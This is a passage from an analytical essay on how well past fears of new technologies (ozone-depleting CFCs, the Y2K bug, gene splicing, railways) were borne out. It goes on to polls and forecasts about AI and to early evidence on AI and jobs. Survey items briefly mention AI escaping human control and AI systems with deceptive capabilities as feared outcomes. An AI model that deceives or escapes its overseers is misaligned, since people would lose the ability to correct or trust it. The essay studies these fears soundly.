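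Vague fears are too easy to vindicate. If a critic lists ten possible harms, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of happening, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will happen. A critic who says only that a technology will be bad for society is even more likely to be right, because almost any widely used technology does some damage. A fear should count as a successful prediction only if it was specific enough to be proven wrong, and anyone scoring a critic's predictions should also count the misses.

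It can be hard to tell whether someone feared a technology for the wrong reason. In 1604 King James I called smoking "harmful to the brain, dangerous to the lungs" (in modern spelling), but he also complained at length that it was a filthy and barbarous custom. He made so many objections that one was fairly likely to be right. However, he also reported that people who cut open the bodies of some heavy smokers had found oily soot inside, which was a better reason to worry about smokers' health than most of the campaigners had three centuries later.

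## Why is the historical record hard to read?

At least four things distort the record of past fears. People sometimes prevent the harm they feared, which makes the warning look silly afterward. Writers collect the cases that suit their argument. Some famous fears were never common, and a few may be inventions. The record also can't include a fear of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to write it down.

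### Chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

It is easier to tell a prevented harm from a false alarm when we know what happened before people took precautions, where they took none, or after they dropped them. By this test, the best example of prevention is the treaty against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery of leaded petrol, helped develop CFCs in 1928 to replace the poisonous gases in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam. They don't burn and are barely toxic, and hardly anyone worried about them for more than 40 years.

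In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most aerosols.

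Before 1985, a critic could have called the alarm over CFCs speculative. That year, British scientists reported that the ozone layer over their Antarctic station had thinned by about a third in spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987 and later tightened it into a phase-out. Chlorine levels in the upper atmosphere peaked in the 1990s, and scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

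Scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and the damage stopped growing once ozone-depleting chemicals declined. An accidental test of the treaty came after 2012, when the decline in one banned CFC slowed sharply. Researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and when those emissions dropped, the faster decline resumed.

The amount of harm prevented is less certain. A simulation published in 2009 found that without controls, two thirds of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2065, but it assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Some countries would surely have cut back before then.

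### The year 2000 bug

Many early computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s people feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would all fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) reports that a significant minority stored bottled water and canned food.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending on the bug at about $100 billion. One estimate of worldwide spending was $500 billion. The failures that followed were minor. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked badly for a while. The committee concluded that the spending had been necessary.

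The Y2K bug was real. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that in 1992 a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer had stored her birth year as "88". When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its factories forward to the end of 1999, the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Gulf Times describes a fault that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. It also reports that a tenth of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards.

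Predictions that the year 2000 bug would cause general collapse relied heavily on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates, of which only about three had trouble with the year 2000. In late 1998, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips across the United States would fail. A year later, test results suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent. Tests detect faults that nobody has repaired yet, so the repair programme is unlikely to explain that drop.

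Countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. That September, the US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. None of these countries had serious problems.

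Defenders of the repairs have several replies:

- Italy did more than people think. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating body.
- Countries that started late could copy American methods, and many did a lot of work in the last two months of 1999.
- Software companies sent their corrections all over the world, so people who did nothing still benefited, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out.
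- Some problems went unreported. Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that people abroad were embarrassed about them (in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*).

These replies are partly right. Corrections from software companies could protect an ordinary office computer in Rome, but they couldn't repair an old program that a bank had written for itself, or a chip inside a pump. Quiggin makes a similar point. If the danger required engineers to check vast numbers of devices one by one, Italy shouldn't have been able to avoid it by using American expertise. If that expertise was enough, Australia could have used it too and saved most of its estimated A$12 billion. Unreported failures can't have been very large either, since a national power cut would be hard to hide.

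The experience of America's small businesses is further evidence against the predicted collapse. Surveys had found many of the more than 23 million businesses unprepared, but few reported trouble. Most seem to have repaired things as they broke. Quiggin thinks nearly everyone could have done this, except the operators of a few critical systems that had to run continuously.

Quiggin also explains why so few people said so at the time. A manager who advised waiting would be blamed for any failure, while one who advised checking everything could credit the checks for a quiet New Year. Any claim of prevention has this problem, because the people who paid for the precautions have a reason to believe they worked. Neither of the main sources is neutral. Thomas ran the international work on the bug at Deloitte, a consulting firm, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles about it in 1999.

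The Y2K repairs probably prevented a lot of wrong bills, late payments and stopped production lines, but there is no good evidence that they prevented the collapse that people stored water to prepare for.

### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading researchers called for the pause that led to the Asilomar meeting.

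About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to restart most of the work under safeguards that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. The riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines in 1976.

The public argument came afterwards, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. In the summer of 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held televised hearings about it. The city council suspended the riskier research and asked a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field, to study the question. After months of hearing evidence and questioning both sides, the panel ended up close to the scientists' own position. It recommended letting the work go ahead with a few more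 safeguards than the national rules required, and the council agreed.

Slovic and colleagues report that leaders in the field soon regretted telling the public about such remote risks. According to a 1978 account they quote, the most frightening scenarios in the debate got the most publicity, and the scientists who had first urged caution became villains.

The evidence that safeguards on recombinant DNA research prevented a disaster is weak. Government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The modified bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules in 1978, and within a few years most experiments were exempt. If the original safeguards had been preventing serious harm, relaxing them should have led to some outbreaks. Laboratories worldwide have since used the technique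 routinely, with no known epidemic of the kind people feared.

That applies only to ordinary experiments, since regulators kept strict controls on the most dangerous ones. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had made it deadly even to many vaccinated mice. People who feared that gene splicing could produce a worse germ were right, but they overestimated how easily it would happen by accident.

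### Lists of foolish panics and ignored warnings

Pessimists Archive is an online project that republishes old newspaper articles attacking things such as bicycles, novels and radio. The clippings are real, but its editors look for fears that now seem foolish, so a reader can't use the collection to learn how often fears turn out to be foolish.

The same problem affects *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013). Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to new media or technologies, especially when young people use them. His examples include comics, video games, online predators, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. He concludes that society should usually adapt to new information technology through education and experience rather than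 restrict it in advance.

Thierer's advice to wait and adapt may be sensible for comics. But nearly all his cases involve information, which rarely kills anyone directly, and the advice would look much worse if they included asbestos and leaded petrol. The term "technopanic" also has the same defect as "moral panic". Thierer considers "threat inflation", or exaggerating a danger, crucial to every technopanic, so a correct fear could never count as one.

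Some of Thierer's evidence is also out of date. To show that new media had not harmed the young, he cited his own 2006 paper, which listed improvements in youth violence, drug abuse and suicide. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 then rose by more than half between 2007 and 2018. Nobody has shown that the internet caused this rise, but falling suicide rates can no longer be used as evidence that the internet is harmless.

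The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports have the opposite bias, since the first volume, published in 2001, covers only neglected warnings. One of its 14 case studies is about the ozone layer and was written by Joe Farman, who led the British team that discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Ozone depletion is also on Hansen and Tickner's list of alleged false alarms.

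Selection can mislead readers even if every case is accurate. In the invented world of 100 technologies, fear was twice as common when the danger was real. But readers of a book about the 24 false alarms would conclude that public fear is worthless, and readers of a book about the 8 missed harms would conclude that people never worry enough. To discover the true pattern, somebody would also have to count the 56 technologies that worried nobody and did no serious harm, and a book about those would probably have few readers.

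### What did early railway passengers fear?

Early railway passengers supposedly feared that they would suffocate or that speed would drive them mad. The usual evidence for the fear of madness is an 1835 report in which Bavaria's royal medical college warned that steam travel would cause "delirium furiosum", a violent frenzy. Many outlets, including Gizmodo, have repeated this as fact.

The report probably never existed. According to *When the World Shook*, an unsigned web essay, the German researcher Michael Schmalenstroer could trace the story back only to the historian Heinrich von Treitschke, who wrote more than 40 years after the supposed warning. Searches of the Bavarian state archives and a transport archive in Nuremberg found nothing. The essay is a weak source because it is unsigned, but producing the report would refute it.

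In a similar story, Dionysius Lardner, a professor in London, declared that passengers on fast trains would suffocate. *Thursday Trivia*, a post on the car blog Hooniverse, notes that there is no record of him holding this opinion. The story may also be older than railways. Lord Campbell, a future lord chancellor, was reportedly advised to break his coach journey to London at York, on the grounds that travelling at eight miles an hour had killed several passengers.

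Fear of tunnels is much better documented. Railway Wonders of the World describes a general belief that tunnels were very unhealthy, a belief that opponents of particular lines encouraged for their own reasons. When Parliament considered the Great Western Railway, the engineers George Stephenson and Isambard Kingdom Brunel had to convince the House of Commons that fumes would not smother passengers in the long tunnel at Box. Experts who reported on the question called such fears "perfectly futile and groundless".

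Those experts were too confident. Steam engines do produce poisonous gas, and in 1944 more than 500 people died near Balvano, in southern Italy, when a steam train stalled in a tunnel. The danger to a passenger on a normal journey was tiny, but the fear of suffocation was not absurd. Later retellings make it look more foolish. IFLScience's *People once believed that women's uteruses would fly out on speeding trains* quotes a *Lancet* passage mocking this early fear, but the journal printed it years after the event.

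The fear of madness also has some basis in newspapers, though later ones. ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* describes a sailor who boarded a train from London in August 1864, accused other passengers of robbing him and tried to climb out of the window. According to History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”*, witnesses to a similar incident thought the man was suffering from alcohol withdrawal, but other newspapers printed so many sensational stories that readers might have thought England had an epidemic of "railway madmen".

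Much of the fear of railways in 1864 was a reasonable worry about sharing a locked compartment with a violent stranger. That July a banker named Thomas Briggs had become the first person murdered on a British train, and passengers had no way to call for help between stations. Britain had had passenger railways for more than 30 years by then, so the fear was hardly a first reaction to a new machine.

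*The Neuroses of the Railway*, by the historian Ralph Harrington, finds that railways met deep anxiety and strong opposition from the beginning, often because they seemed unnatural. Yet the Liverpool and Manchester Railway carried more than 400,000 passengers in its first full year. No opinion polls exist to show how many people were too frightened to board.

The legends make the public look more foolish than it was because they have displaced accounts of more sensible fears. In 1842 a train crashed and caught fire near Versailles, killing at least 50 people, many of them trapped in locked carriages. Anyone afraid to ride in a locked carriage after that was responding to evidence. Popular articles seldom mention this fear, perhaps because it is less entertaining than the legends.

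### Fears that nobody could have recorded

People have sometimes feared that a new technology would kill everyone. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. No such fear in the historical record has come true, but the record could not include one that did, because nobody would have survived to write it.

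In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that we could not have survived to observe. They argued that ignoring it makes us underestimate the risk of extinction. If a thousand planets each faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction, about 800 would survive. Historians on those planets would find no extinctions in their records, just as they would if their planets had faced no risk.

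Other philosophers think survival still counts as evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all of its expert marksmen miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that there is no special bias to correct.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence of safety makes little practical difference for a single technology. Suppose a technology either had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone or was harmless, and the two seemed equally likely beforehand. Once people have survived it, the chance that it was the dangerous kind is still 50 per cent if survival counts for nothing, and 44 per cent if survival counts as ordinary evidence. If it does count, surviving five such technologies, all dangerous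 or all harmless, would lower the chance to 25 per cent. But it is hard to name a technology before nuclear weapons that could have killed everyone, so humanity has had few chances to learn this way.

Evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival avoids the problem. Physicists defended the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck very dense stars for billions of years with more energy than the machine could produce. If such collisions made dangerous black holes, those stars should have disappeared. Astronomers can still see them, and their fate didn't depend on ours.

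The survivorship argument is also limited because people would survive smaller catastrophes and write about them. Suppose that for every disaster that kills everyone, there are ten that kill at least 1 per cent of the world's population but leave survivors. A 20 per cent risk of extinction per century would then imply about two of these smaller disasters per century, and the chance of a century with none would be about 14 per cent.

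No technological accident that historians agree on has killed a thousandth of the world's population. Covid-19 would be an exception if it came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. Deliberate use of technology has killed far more people. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity. So the record is decent evidence that new technologies don't often cause enormous accidents.

The historical record is much weaker evidence about dangers that can't happen first on a smaller scale. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might set off a runaway nuclear reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. They could not learn from a smaller accident first, so they had to rely on calculations.

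## What do people fear about AI, and how good are their forecasts?

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether they are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52 per cent of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 were more concerned than excited, while 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

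Most of the rise in concern came in a single year, after ChatGPT came out. The share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI went from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. The overall share has hardly changed since, even though AI has become far more capable. But between 2023 and 2026 it rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Public concern is therefore a poor measure of how powerful AI is.

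In a different poll, of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too fast", as did 54 per cent of Republicans.

Among the 37 countries in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the United States was the third most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). A year earlier, in a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of people were mainly concerned about AI and 16 per cent mainly excited.

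People in rich countries tend to worry more about AI. In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that people in the United States and Canada had the most negative views of what AI would do to society, and Nigerians had the most positive. But income can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea is also rich and only 16 per cent of people there were mainly concerned in the 2025 Pew survey.

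### Losing jobs or losing control

Job loss is the most consistent worry in these polls. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and only 5 per cent expected it to create more. Many people also say they worry about humans losing control of AI, but the number depends a good deal on how pollsters ask the question.

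AP-NORC asked people how important each of several goals should be to the government. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, so they could easily call all of them important. They could also want AI kept under control without thinking it likely to escape.

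People asked to name their own worry may be more likely to mention jobs. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks that could run day and night. He is only one person, but Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite earlier research in which most Americans worried more about concrete problems such as job loss than about human extinction.

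That may be changing. Zhang and Johnson report that many people in the Public First poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. They don't say whether people raised this themselves or were responding to a scenario in the questionnaire. A good test would ask a random half of the participants an open question and give the other half a list of fears. If loss of control came up often in both halves, it would be hard to dismiss as a worry that pollsters had suggested.

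### Seventy-one scenarios

Brauner and colleagues compared 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each was, how much risk it posed to them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

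| In ten years, AI… | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public | Good or bad: experts | Good or bad: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |
| escapes human control | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| supervises our private life | 61 | 56 | 65 | 67 | −67 | −51 |
| makes people lonely | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 | −48 | −44 |
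| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 | 3 | −34 |
| drives cars by itself | 60 | 69 | −11 | 36 | 50 | 4 |

The experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs. The two groups rated the risk similarly, but the public thought the job losses would be bad, while the experts were close to neutral. Teaching the public what experts expect would therefore do little to settle this disagreement. The experts also thought AI was less likely to threaten their own careers than members of the public did, which may help explain why they were less negative about other people losing jobs.

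The disagreement about extinction looks more factual, but the public's answers to that question are hard to take at face value. On average, people rated AI supervising their private lives as worse than AI destroying humanity, and loneliness as about equally bad. Hardly anyone would defend that ranking after thinking about it. Participants spent about ten minutes on the whole survey, and the public's average ratings mostly stayed closer to the middle of the scale than the experts'. Some of the gap between −76 and −20 could come from people who had no firm opinion and chose an answer near the middle.

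The public also gave risk more weight relative to benefit than experts did, though benefit mattered more to both groups. Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how strongly perceived risk and perceived benefit were each linked to people's overall opinion of AI. Perceived benefit had 3.19 times as much influence as perceived risk among experts and 1.95 times as much among the public.

The figure of 3.19 is very uncertain because so few experts took part. Even if we count only the uncertainty about how much risk mattered to them, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. The experts were also mostly men and had a median age of 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, so some of the differences between the groups may not be due to expertise.

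People who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, and the correlation was much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic would explain why people who see more risk see less benefit. Experts may find it easier to think of AI as both dangerous and useful.

Knowing more about AI doesn't always make people less worried. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier. They also cite research in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more.

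### Is AI a dreaded risk?

AI seems to have most of the traits that raise dread risk and unknown risk. It is new, ordinary people can't easily avoid it, and many doubt that humans will stay in control. Brauner and colleagues followed the psychometric approach but measured risk and benefit instead of dread and unknown risk, so their results are only indirect evidence of where AI falls on those two dimensions.

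The public gave some of its highest risk ratings to AI supervising private life (67), knowing everything about a person (61) and escaping human control (57). All three involve a loss of control or choice, but only the last suggests mass death. AI destroying humanity was rated lower, at 42. Much of the fear of nuclear power, by contrast, reflected how bad people thought a disastrous year could be.

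People may dread AI more because they can't control or avoid it than because it could kill many of them at once. But people were asked about risk to "yourself personally", and they may have rated extinction low because they thought it wouldn't happen. Self-driving cars fit the idea about control better, because passengers give up control of the vehicle. The public thought these cars were likely and rated them far riskier than the experts did. The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, though, so it can't show that losing control caused the higher ratings.

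### What worries the experts?

The academics in Brauner's study were less worried than the public, but other experts are very worried. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate how severe the harm from 24 risks would be over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds can read one another's reasoning and change their answers.

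The five risks with the highest ratings were:

- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- competition that leads developers or countries to release unsafe systems
- people using AI for weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false information

If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent, and the chance was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with practical precautions, they put it above 10 per cent for five risks, including environmental harm and a category that combined inequality and unemployment.

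These figures are less frightening than they sound, because "catastrophe" could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An expert could think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe through unemployment without expecting it to kill anybody.

The separate estimates are also hard to believe together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the experts probably had a lower combined chance in mind. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Experts willing to complete a three-round survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

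Even so, the panel shared several of the American public's priorities. Both groups took unemployment and environmental damage seriously, and the public's wish for human control fits the experts' concern about dangerous capabilities. The experts considered a race between developers or countries one of the most serious dangers, while slightly under half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a high priority. But the public rated goals for the government and the experts rated harms, so it's unclear how closely their rankings agree.

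The difference between the two groups of experts may be more important. Academics who work on AI rated the destruction of humanity within ten years very unlikely, while the Delphi panel gave substantial probabilities to lesser catastrophes within five. These answers are compatible, but a journalist could cite the first study to report that experts are calmer than the public, or the second to report that they are alarmed.

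### Worry without high expectations

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* suggests that the public's worry about AI does not come from expecting the technology to become extremely powerful very soon. In April and May 2026, for the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute put the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting).

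| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-level scale | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
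| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |

The scale in the fourth row ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The public therefore expected AI to matter somewhat more than credit cards, while experts expected it to matter as much as electricity. The last row gives forecasts of when AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The public's forecast was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

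So the public expected AI to improve more slowly and matter less, yet was less optimistic about its effects. People can fear for their jobs without believing in superhuman AI, because a mediocre system that answers phones cheaply could put a call centre out of business. Someone who expects that kind of AI, and doesn't expect it to cure diseases or make the country much richer, has good reason to think the effects will be bad overall.

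Experts may also be more optimistic because they make their living from AI. That may explain part of the gap, but superforecasters were the most optimistic group, and most of them presumably don't work in the field. Distrust of politicians is another possible explanation. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well. But Sjöberg found that trust usually explains only a small part of how risky people think other technologies are.

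The most worried members of the public might be the ones who expect fast progress, even though the public on average expects slow progress. Brauner's German data provide a partial check. People who thought the 71 scenarios were more likely saw slightly more risk in AI (correlation 0.21) and slightly more benefit (correlation 0.14), and their overall opinion of AI was about the same as everyone else's. Experts who expected more from AI, by contrast, also tended to think better of it.

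People seem to worry mainly about who will gain and lose from AI and how it will affect work and relationships, so it would be a mistake to treat their worry as a forecast that very powerful AI is close. If the experts are right about the pace of AI progress, the public may even be underestimating the dangers that depend on how capable AI becomes, such as losing control of it.

There is already some evidence that the public underestimates how fast AI will improve. Survey respondents predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The public's median answer was 3 hours, compared with 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organization that runs the test, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

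### How accurate have the forecasts been?

The best test of forecasting skill in this area is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. Its organizers asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and surveyed a separate sample of educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the first 38 questions with known answers.

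The public's forecasts scored 1.82 standard deviations below those of the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. This score covers every subject, so it doesn't measure how well the public did on AI alone. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Anyone who expected dramatic changes would have lost points, which may be part of the reason the public scored so badly. It also explains why the individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending current trends.

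AI was an exception because it improved much faster than the forecasters expected. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| AI score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
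| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters were generally good at forecasting but did worst on these questions. A habit of expecting little change works well for most subjects but badly for one that is changing quickly. Superforecasters have since raised their estimate of AI's impact, by 0.39 levels on the ten-level scale between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. That was about twice as much as experts raised theirs, while the public raised its estimate by only 0.07.

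This record gives no good reason to prefer the public's forecasts, but it weakens the argument that the public's fears can be dismissed because the people with the best forecasting records are relaxed about AI. Those people badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, although that doesn't make them wrong about its dangers. Across the tournament, people who forecast the first 38 questions accurately were about as worried about long-term catastrophes as those who did badly.

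Averaging many people's forecasts can improve accuracy. The median forecast of the tournament participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. But averaging only cancels errors that differ from person to person. If most people exaggerate the chance of rare events, as participants in the causes-of-death study exaggerated deaths from botulism, the average of a large poll will also be too high.

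### Five per cent or one in 15 million?

The shared error can be enormous for very unlikely events. The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Others saw the odds of some rare events and then answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

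Small probabilities are awkward to express as percentages. Somebody who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1 or 5 per cent because those numbers look small, and few people would think to write 0.00001. Asking for odds makes tiny chances easier to express, but the examples of rare events could also have pushed people towards answers that were too low. So the experiment doesn't show that the public really believes the lower figure. Changing the format had a similar effect on estimates of influenza deaths in Fischhoff and MacGregor's study.

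Question format affects comparisons between the public and specialists. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of roughly a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. A public estimate of 5 per cent for extinction from any cause looks close to that, but the format may explain the agreement if the same people would have answered 1 in 15 million on a different form. A poll can still show whether people consider AI more dangerous than climate change or nuclear war, because rankings tend to change less than numerical estimates when the format changes.

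## Which fears about AI have come true so far?

Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some fears about AI can be checked against events. As with older technologies, whether a fear has come true depends on what harm people expected, how much of it and by when. Few people who fear AI say how much harm they expect or when, so the verdicts below, as of early December 2026, are provisional.

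| Fear | Verdict so far | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes people's jobs | Much smaller than feared for the whole workforce; too early for young workers | Graduate unemployment rising faster than other people's, or experienced workers losing ground too |
| Fake content swings elections | Much smaller than feared in 2024, and partly misdirected | Good evidence that AI content changed a result |
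| Criminals imitate voices and faces | Borne out, though the cost is uncertain | Evidence that victims would have lost as much without AI |
| Chatbots harm their users | Probably borne out for some users; too early to know how many | Studies comparing similar people with and without chatbots |
| People lose skills | Too early | Experiments that last for years |
| AI acts outside human control | Too early | An escape that did serious damage or that nobody could stop |

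### Jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast about jobs that included a size and a date. He said that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030.

There is little sign of mass job losses from AI yet. Brookings and the Budget Lab at Yale analyzed how Americans were spread across occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations stayed broadly stable, whereas the most exposed occupations should have lost workers if AI were automating jobs on a large scale.

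The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service. The August 2026 revision, with data up to June, puts the gap at 19 per cent. If employment of young people in less exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, a gap of 19 per cent would mean that their employment in exposed occupations had fallen from 100 to about 89.

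This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or adjust for rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Part of the gap also predates generative AI. The researchers call their findings early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

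Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in the American government's monthly household survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was no higher than usual in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

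Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café is counted as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but is missing from an exposed occupation in ADP's. The household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than a payroll database of millions, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment. French data fit this reading. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues find that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from that at other firms.

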